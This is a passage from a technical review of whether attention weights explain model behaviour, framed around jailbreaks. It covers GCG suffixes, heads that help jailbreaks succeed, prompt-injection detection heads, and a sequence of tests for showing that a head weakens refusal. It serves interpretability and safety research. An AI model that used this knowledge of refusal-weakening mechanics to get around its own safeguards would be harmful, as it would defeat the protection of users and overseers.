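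A large weight on the first token therefore reveals little about the text. Leaving that token out of a chart isn't always enough, because a sink can form anywhere, as *Surgery* (2026) notes. The paper also shows that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. If a token in a jailbreak suffix became a sink, its large weight would suggest that the attack worked through that token, even though hardly any information flowed from it.

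Sinks can still affect the answer, because they take attention away from other tokens. If a sink's share fell from 0.90 to 0.45, the other tokens' combined share would rise from 0.10 to 0.55, and each would contribute 5.5 times as much if their relative weights stayed the same. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* cites a proposal by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between positions, but says the question remains open.

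### From position to word

Earlier heads copy information between positions, so a large contribution from one position may reflect information from elsewhere in the text rather than the word there. In the Claude Haiku 3.5 example, the word "a" attracted attention because its position held information about Zambia.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT using gradients, which show how sensitive a vector is to small changes in each input word. The word at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word had more influence than the word at that position in 30% of cases.

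The same study gives reasons not to overstate the problem. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is well above an equal share, which would be less than 2%. Brunner and colleagues also trained a simple linear map to recover the original word from the last layer's vector, and it was right 93% of the time when choosing among the words of the same text. The position therefore still holds information about its word, but a particular head might copy something else from it.

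In a chat model, a suffix can't affect the request tokens before it, but suffix tokens can hold information that heads in earlier layers copied from the request. A template token that attends to the suffix could therefore be retrieving part of the request.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both start by adjusting each layer's attention pattern A, averaged over its heads:

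adjusted pattern = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, representing the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream. The first method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the products. The second, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow through the network.

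Suppose "fell" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Rain" in the first layer, and "night" gives 0.6 of its attention to "fell" in the second. The adjustment halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.3. Along this path, rollout assigns "Rain" their product, 0.12, while attention flow assigns it up to 0.3, the smaller of the two.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, it should rely on "key". They blanked out one word at a time, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the results with the attention scores. The table shows the average rank correlations.

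| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw weights work well in the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, and poorly after that. Rollout and flow do much better in the later layers of this small model. But on DistilBERT, a larger model trained to classify sentence sentiment, none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14 with gradient-based importance.

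Both methods also ignore what the OV circuits copy. Abnar and Zuidema add that, in models with a causal mask, the scores favour early tokens unless researchers correct for this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as an approximation of how a model's vectors change.

### From contribution to answer

The best-known dispute about attention weights is whether they explain a model's output. It began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, on tasks such as judging film reviews and identifying diagnoses from hospital notes. A single attention layer then averaged the vectors these networks produced to give an answer.

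If attention weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace found that the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because each vector in the recurrent network can hold information from the whole text.

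Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found very different weights that highlighted "was" and gave almost the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. Many other texts gave similar results. The hospital notes of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

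Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead removed items from the attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, then checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In one set of models, the items were whole sentences. For 8.7% of texts in one dataset, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3%. But across four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts.

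Redundancy probably explains part of this result, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared removing them in order of attention weight with removing them in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information before the attention layer, the texts in which the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those in which the weight order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, the weights were generally at least as good a guide as the gradients. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance.

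In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

They proposed four tests. In the first, they trained models with equal attention weights on every word. On two news tasks, these models did almost as well as the originals, so those tasks are of little use for testing whether learned attention is informative. In the second, they retrained the original model from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary from this alone. On the diabetes task, the weights varied widely for patients without the diagnosis.

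For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. For the fourth, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original models, but with attention weights as different as possible from the originals'. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score with each set of weights, including those from the fourth test. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

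| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful even to a network that hadn't learned them, so they can't be arbitrary. The alternative weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks. But the fourth test also produced models with clearly different weights and nearly the same predictions, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case.

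Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can give the same output in transformers too. This is possible whenever a text has at least two more tokens than there are numbers in each of the head's value vectors (64 in BERT). For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A jailbreak could therefore shift a head's attention without changing its output.

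The proof doesn't address whether the head's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) takes the keys into account and finds that the output determines the weights more often than the proof suggests, though not always.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, and a faithful one identifies what produced the output. Attention weights may be good enough for a plausible explanation. But the claim that a jailbreak depends on a certain token is causal, so it needs a faithful one.

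### When the weights carry the answer

The attention pattern can carry information regardless of what the highlighted words mean. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. For example, a classifier could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Later parts of the network could then tell the reviews apart by the position of the attended word.

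To test this, Bai and colleagues let a film-review classifier attend only to the first five words of a review and to four extra tokens, A, B, C and D. The extra tokens were the same in every review, so they carried no information about any particular one. In the simplest version of the model, 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews went to A, and 93.4% in negative reviews went to B, C and D. With a different network after the attention layer, the extra tokens received only 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews but still received 85.2% in negative ones.

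In this experiment, the large weights affect the answer even though the words they fall on give no information about the film. The same could happen with chat-template tokens, which are also identical in every prompt. A head might attend to one of them when a request is harmful and to another when it isn't, and later layers could use the difference. A chart would then highlight formatting tokens even though the head's attention depended on whether the request was harmful.

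### Evidence from large language models

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all tested small classifiers, mostly recurrent ones, with only one or two attention layers. Their figures can't be assumed to apply to a chat model with 1,024 heads. Large models have more layers to mix information and more heads to compensate for one another, which would make single weights less reliable. On the other hand, the residual stream preserves some information about each token at its own position.

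*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. On average, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Attention to the instruction therefore didn't explain why the model sometimes failed to follow it.

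These figures are averages over all heads, so a few heads could have behaved differently. In Gupta and Tembey's prompt-injection experiments, attention in a small set of selected heads did separate successful attacks from harmless prompts. This makes it more likely that averaging hid something, but it doesn't show that those heads caused the attacks to succeed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues came closer to a causal test with hijacking suppression. Weakening the links with the largest attention weights stopped most of the GCG attacks that had succeeded, so large weights evidently helped to locate links that mattered. Weakening randomly chosen links for comparison would show how much of the effect depends on choosing them by weight.

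### What attention weights can establish

A very small weight supports a firmer conclusion than a large one, because a token's direct contribution can't exceed its weight multiplied by the length of its vector. In the most variable BERT head that Kobayashi and colleagues found, the longest vector had a length of 12.66, so a token with a weight of 0.01 could contribute at most about 0.13. Where the mask sets a weight to zero, the head gets no information from that position.

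This limit applies only to what one head reads directly from one position. Many small weights can add up, and the head can also get information about a token through another position that it attends to.

Showing that a token matters takes more evidence than a large attention weight. For the suffix token with a weight of 0.40, researchers could first multiply the weight by the token's transformed vector and check how far the result points towards or away from refusal. Replacing the token with harmless ones would test whether the contribution depends on that token. Researchers could then block the head's link to the token in successful attacks and check whether the model refuses. As a control, they could block the same head's links to other tokens with similar contributions. If only blocking the suffix link restores refusal, the token matters to the answer through that head.

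## Does a readable pattern show what a head does?

Suppose a chart shows that, in successful jailbreaks, a head at the last chat-template token gives most of its attention to the attack tokens. This doesn't establish that the head's function is to detect or obey attacks, or that it helps the jailbreak succeed. The claim about function depends on what the head responds to and writes across all kinds of text, while the causal claim depends on whether the model would refuse if the head behaved differently. Either can be true without the other. A head could detect attacks reliably even though no later layer uses its output, and a head with an unrelated function could help a jailbreak by accident.

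### From pattern to function

Researchers looking for jailbreak heads usually start with jailbreak prompts, but attack text shares several properties with harmless text. A GCG suffix is an unusual string, many handwritten attacks contain an instruction, and both often come late in the prompt. A head that responds to any of these properties will attend to attack tokens, so a chart drawn only from attacks can't show which one it is responding to.

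Harmless control prompts can distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how three hypothetical heads would respond to an attack that combines an odd string with an instruction. The added text has the same length and position in every row, so length can't explain differences between rows.

| Text added after the request | Attention from a head that reads unusual strings | Attention from a head that reads the latest instruction | Attention from a head that reads what makes the attack work |
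|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | High | High | High |
| Random serial number | High | Low | Low |
| Instruction to answer in French | Low | High | Low |
| Failed attack of the same kind | High | High | Low |

Most charts show only the first row, where the three heads look identical. A test should add the serial number and the French instruction to the end of both harmless and harmful requests, because a head might respond to odd text only when the topic is dangerous. Moving the added text in front of the request would show whether a head simply favours recent tokens.

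In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in the last row using real jailbreaks. The models attended to the attack text, but just as strongly when they refused as when they complied. In these experiments, attention to the attack indicated that an attack was present, but not whether it was working. A simple classifier could still predict the outcome from the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, so the models did contain information about it. The attention measures were coarse and could have missed a few unusual heads, like the ones Gupta and Tembey selected to detect prompt injections.

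Even a well-controlled pattern may show only part of what a head does, as with the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only 14 heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to have a single task, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. The researchers checked one case without autoencoders by ablating every head in layer 10 on two tasks, and head 10.2 had the largest effect on both. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that continues sequences but also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and favours larger numbers. Someone who tested it only on sequences would have described it accurately but incompletely.

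Some labels describe only a minority of a head's behaviour. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) names each head after the pattern that explains the most examples. Under this rule, a head can be labelled a bracket-matching head when brackets explain only 30% of its examples and 40% remain unexplained. The label "jailbreak head" could describe a head's behaviour just as poorly.

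Ablation doesn't solve this problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function is responsible. If removing a supposed attack detector changes how often the model refuses, the cause could be something else the head does.

A function can also be spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model, with 67 million parameters, into simple parts that each have a limited function. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads, even for behaviour as basic as attending to the previous token. The same could happen in a larger chat model. Someone reading a chart would then notice the head with the clearest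 pattern, although that head might contribute only a small part of the function.

### From function to cause

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads with the expected attention pattern affect the answer in four short tasks. The study used three models that apply about a billion parameters to each token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other tasks are to give a later year than the one in the prompt, continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and recall which city a person lives in.

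For each task, Xu selected heads, usually five, that attended strongly to the token with the relevant information. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows five of the results, with changes in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Selected heads attend to | Accuracy before | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
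|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Pythia | The starting decade | 99.6% | −69 | 0 |
| Name | OLMoE | The correct name | 58.6% | −18 | −1 |
| Name | Pythia | The correct name | 90.4% | +7 | +3 |
| Sequence | OLMoE | The latest item | 76.3% | −2 | −21 |
| City | Pythia | The correct city | 49.0% | +37 | −8 |

The heads in the first two rows matter in the way their patterns suggest, but those in the third row don't. One of Pythia's selected heads gave the correct name about 20 times as much attention as the wrong one, a higher ratio than for any head in the other two models. Removing it along with four similar heads did no harm. Xu's explanation is that earlier heads have already computed the answer, and these later heads attend to the correct name as a result. A head could likewise attend to attack tokens because the attack has already taken effect in earlier layers.

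The fourth row shows no sign of a causal role either, though its control is unreliable. Some of the selected heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any group of heads can be destructive, and the random results varied widely.

In the last row, removing the selected heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. When Xu removed each of the five heads alone, accuracy also rose, by 13 to 23 points. The heads attended to the correct city, but four of them mainly used the first token as an attention sink, and Xu suggests that their output interfered with the task. Excluding sink heads from the selection fixed the problem in Pythia, but in OLMo it excluded the heads that performed the task. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads also raised its accuracy on the name task by 26 points.

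None of these models had to refuse anything, and each prompt had a clear right answer. Twelve combinations of task and model are too few to estimate how often attention patterns mislead, and Xu notes that only the city task in Pythia clearly shows selected heads interfering. Still, in jailbreaks too, a head with a readable pattern may help, hinder or do nothing. A head that attends to attack tokens could strengthen refusal, as Yin and colleagues' safety-aligned heads appear to do. The type of head that mattered most for a task also differed between models, so a pattern linked to jailbreaks in one model needs testing again in others.

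Gautam and colleagues ran a more direct test on jailbreaks. They shortlisted heads by how much the size of their output changed, then used ablation to choose among them. Setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero reduced compliance with new jailbreak prompts and left answers to harmless prompts close to normal. Some heads therefore help jailbreaks succeed, even though attention to the attack didn't distinguish success from failure. Scaling the heads' outputs or adjusting their attention had weak and inconsistent effects, so a partial intervention can fail to reveal that a head helps jailbreaks succeed.

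### Why removing a head may change nothing

Xu's result for Pythia's name task is more complicated than the table suggests. Removing another group of heads, which attend to the wrong name, lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. The heads that attend to the correct name seemed unimportant when removed alone, but removing them after the other group lowered accuracy by another 20 points.

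One possible reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* described this for whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for single heads in models of several sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete, so it usually hides only part of a head's contribution.

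In some cases, it hides most of it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the name task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the correct name to the output. The model's preference for that name, measured as a difference in logits, was 2.57. Removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would predict. (Xu reports that GPT-2 small barely manages the name task at all, so results on it may depend on how the prompts are written.)

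Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's importance twice:

backup score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

If removing a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 2.0 after the main heads are removed, its score is 1.9. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does one that matters equally in both cases. This method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best measure that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

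A head that is already active can compensate for the failure of another, although the term "backup" suggests that it stays idle until then. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. If the main heads no longer promote the correct name, these heads suppress it less. Two of them account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. Other heads in the same model compensate by a different mechanism.

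Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They adjusted an important component's signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much a later component supported the answer, which typically followed a straight line:

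contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that doesn't depend on the adjusted signal, and γ is the strength of the connection. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. The later component normally contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which opposes the answer. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5, which supports the answer, even though nothing has switched on.

In four chat models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Most of this evidence concerns neurons and other small parts of the network, not whole heads. In GPT-2 small, though, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also followed the line, all with negative slopes. The other three may work by a different mechanism, so the evidence doesn't rule out true backups.

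Under either explanation, a null result from removing one head doesn't prove the head is irrelevant. This applies to Kwon's null result for single heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and possibly to the weak effects of scaling heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Still, a null result is evidence against the claim that an attack depends on that head alone.

An insensitive measure can also produce a null result. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the wrong name barely changed accuracy on the name task but cut the average preference for the correct name from 3.95 to 0.95. The attack success rate has the same weakness, because a head can shift a model towards refusal without changing its answer. Researchers should also measure the refusal signal, or the difference in logits between a refusing and an agreeing first word.

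### Blocking what one head reads

Removing a head tests all of its effects together. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used a narrower test, key blocking, which stops one head from attending to chosen tokens. Softmax then divides the head's attention among the remaining tokens, and other heads work as usual. The attention knockouts described earlier block attention to the chosen tokens in every head.

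In the medical coding study, Qwen3-14B reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in writing, and then produces codes one character at a time. The first letter selects a broad group of codes, and a later character may separate the right code from a similar one the model mentioned earlier. At that character, head L30H11 gives 0.33 of its attention to earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 0.02 for random heads. This pattern suggests that the head compares the two codes.

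Saha Roy measured the model's preference for the character it wrote over the alternatives, first with the head's output replaced by an average and then with the head unable to read the named tokens. The share of the head's effect that depends on those tokens is

share = loss from blocking the named tokens / loss from removing the head

If removing a head lowers the preference by 0.5 and blocking the tokens lowers it by 0.4, the share is 0.8. As a control, Saha Roy blocked the same number of similar tokens elsewhere, such as mentions of other codes. The table shows average losses. It also shows median shares for cases where removing the head had a clear effect.

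| Head | Named tokens | Loss, head removed | Loss, named tokens blocked | Loss, control tokens blocked | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L30H11 | Similar code | 0.27 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| L38H39 | Similar code | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| L28H21 | Chosen group of codes | 0.28 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| L26H36 | Chosen group of codes | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

These results support the claim that the heads act through the tokens they attend to. They also show that the attention pattern is a poor guide to how much of a head's effect depends on those tokens. L28H21 and L26H36 give almost the same attention to the chosen group of codes (0.45 and 0.47), but blocking that attention removes 70% of one head's effect and only 33% of the other's.

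Blocking L30H11's named tokens did more damage on average than removing the head, probably because the head still produces an output when those tokens are blocked, and its redirected attention may add misleading information. The control doesn't fully address this because it matches the number of blocked tokens, not the amount of attention they receive. If a head gives 0.33 of its attention to the named tokens and 0.01 to the control tokens, blocking the control tokens hardly changes its output. A stricter control would block other tokens that receive about 0.33 of the attention in total.

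The experiment also doesn't show what information L30H11 takes from the earlier mention. Saha Roy replaced the mention with neutral filler, an unrelated code or a code from another category in the same group. All three replacements lowered the model's preference by about 1.0 to 1.1 on average, so there is no evidence that the head uses the identity of the similar code. In a typical case, L30H11 and L38H39 together accounted for only 9% of the change, so most of it reached the answer through other paths in the model.

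Attention to the right tokens also doesn't show whether a head supports or opposes the model's choice. Saha Roy compared how strongly different heads' attention favoured the chosen group's part of the code list, where 1 means no preference. The 16 heads that most supported the choice of group scored 3.5, the 16 that most opposed it scored 3.1, and random heads scored 0.9.

Some heads also affect almost any prediction. When Saha Roy scored random letters at places where the model wasn't choosing a code, 591 of the 1,600 heads still had a statistically reliable effect. Subtracting this background effect removed the false positives. A jailbreak study could measure the background effect on harmless prompts.

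Key blocking should also work in a chat model, where researchers would block the attack tokens and measure the refusal signal, but the percentages from medical coding don't apply to jailbreaks. A refusal is also harder to tie to one token than a character in a code is, because a model may begin to refuse and then comply. Researchers would therefore need to block the attack tokens at every template position and while the model writes its answer. Even then, the head could read copies of the attack tokens' information at other positions.

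### Testing the claim in order

Each row of the table describes a test for one part of the claim "this head reads attack tokens and thereby weakens refusal". Researchers should choose the head using one set of prompts and run the tests on another.

| Part of the claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The head responds to attacks | Compare its attention to attack text with its attention to odd strings and late instructions of the same length and position | It attends to the harmless text just as much |
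| 2. It writes against refusal | Project what it adds for the attack tokens onto the refusal direction | The contribution is close to zero or points towards refusal |
| 3. Its output affects the attack | In successful attacks, replace its output with its output on the plain request, which the model refuses; do the same with random heads from the same layers | The refusal signal rises no more than with random heads, even after a search for backups |
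| 4. The effect depends on the attack tokens | Stop only this head from reading them; separately, block other tokens that receive as much attention | Blocking the attack tokens restores no more refusal than the control |
| 5. The content of those tokens matters | Keep the attention pattern, but replace the values the head copies from the attack tokens with values from harmless text | The refusal signal doesn't rise |
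| 6. The effect is specific to attacks | Repeat the replacement from test 3 on harmless prompts | The model starts refusing those too |

Test 2 suits heads in middle and late layers. It doesn't measure indirect effects, so researchers could go straight to test 3 for an early head.

If test 3 gives a null result, researchers should look for backup heads. They could restore the original head's output and then restore each of the other heads in turn, looking for any whose effect has grown. If restoring the backups alone brings back refusal just as effectively as restoring them together with the original head, the attack doesn't need the original head.

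Test 5 separates two ways in which attending to the attack could weaken refusal. The head might copy something from the attack that opposes refusal, or the attack might take attention away from the request. Key blocking (test 4) reverses both effects, because it stops the copying and returns some attention to the request. Replacing the values (test 5) changes only what the head copies. If refusal returns in test 4 but not in test 5, the head probably weakens refusal by attending less to the request.
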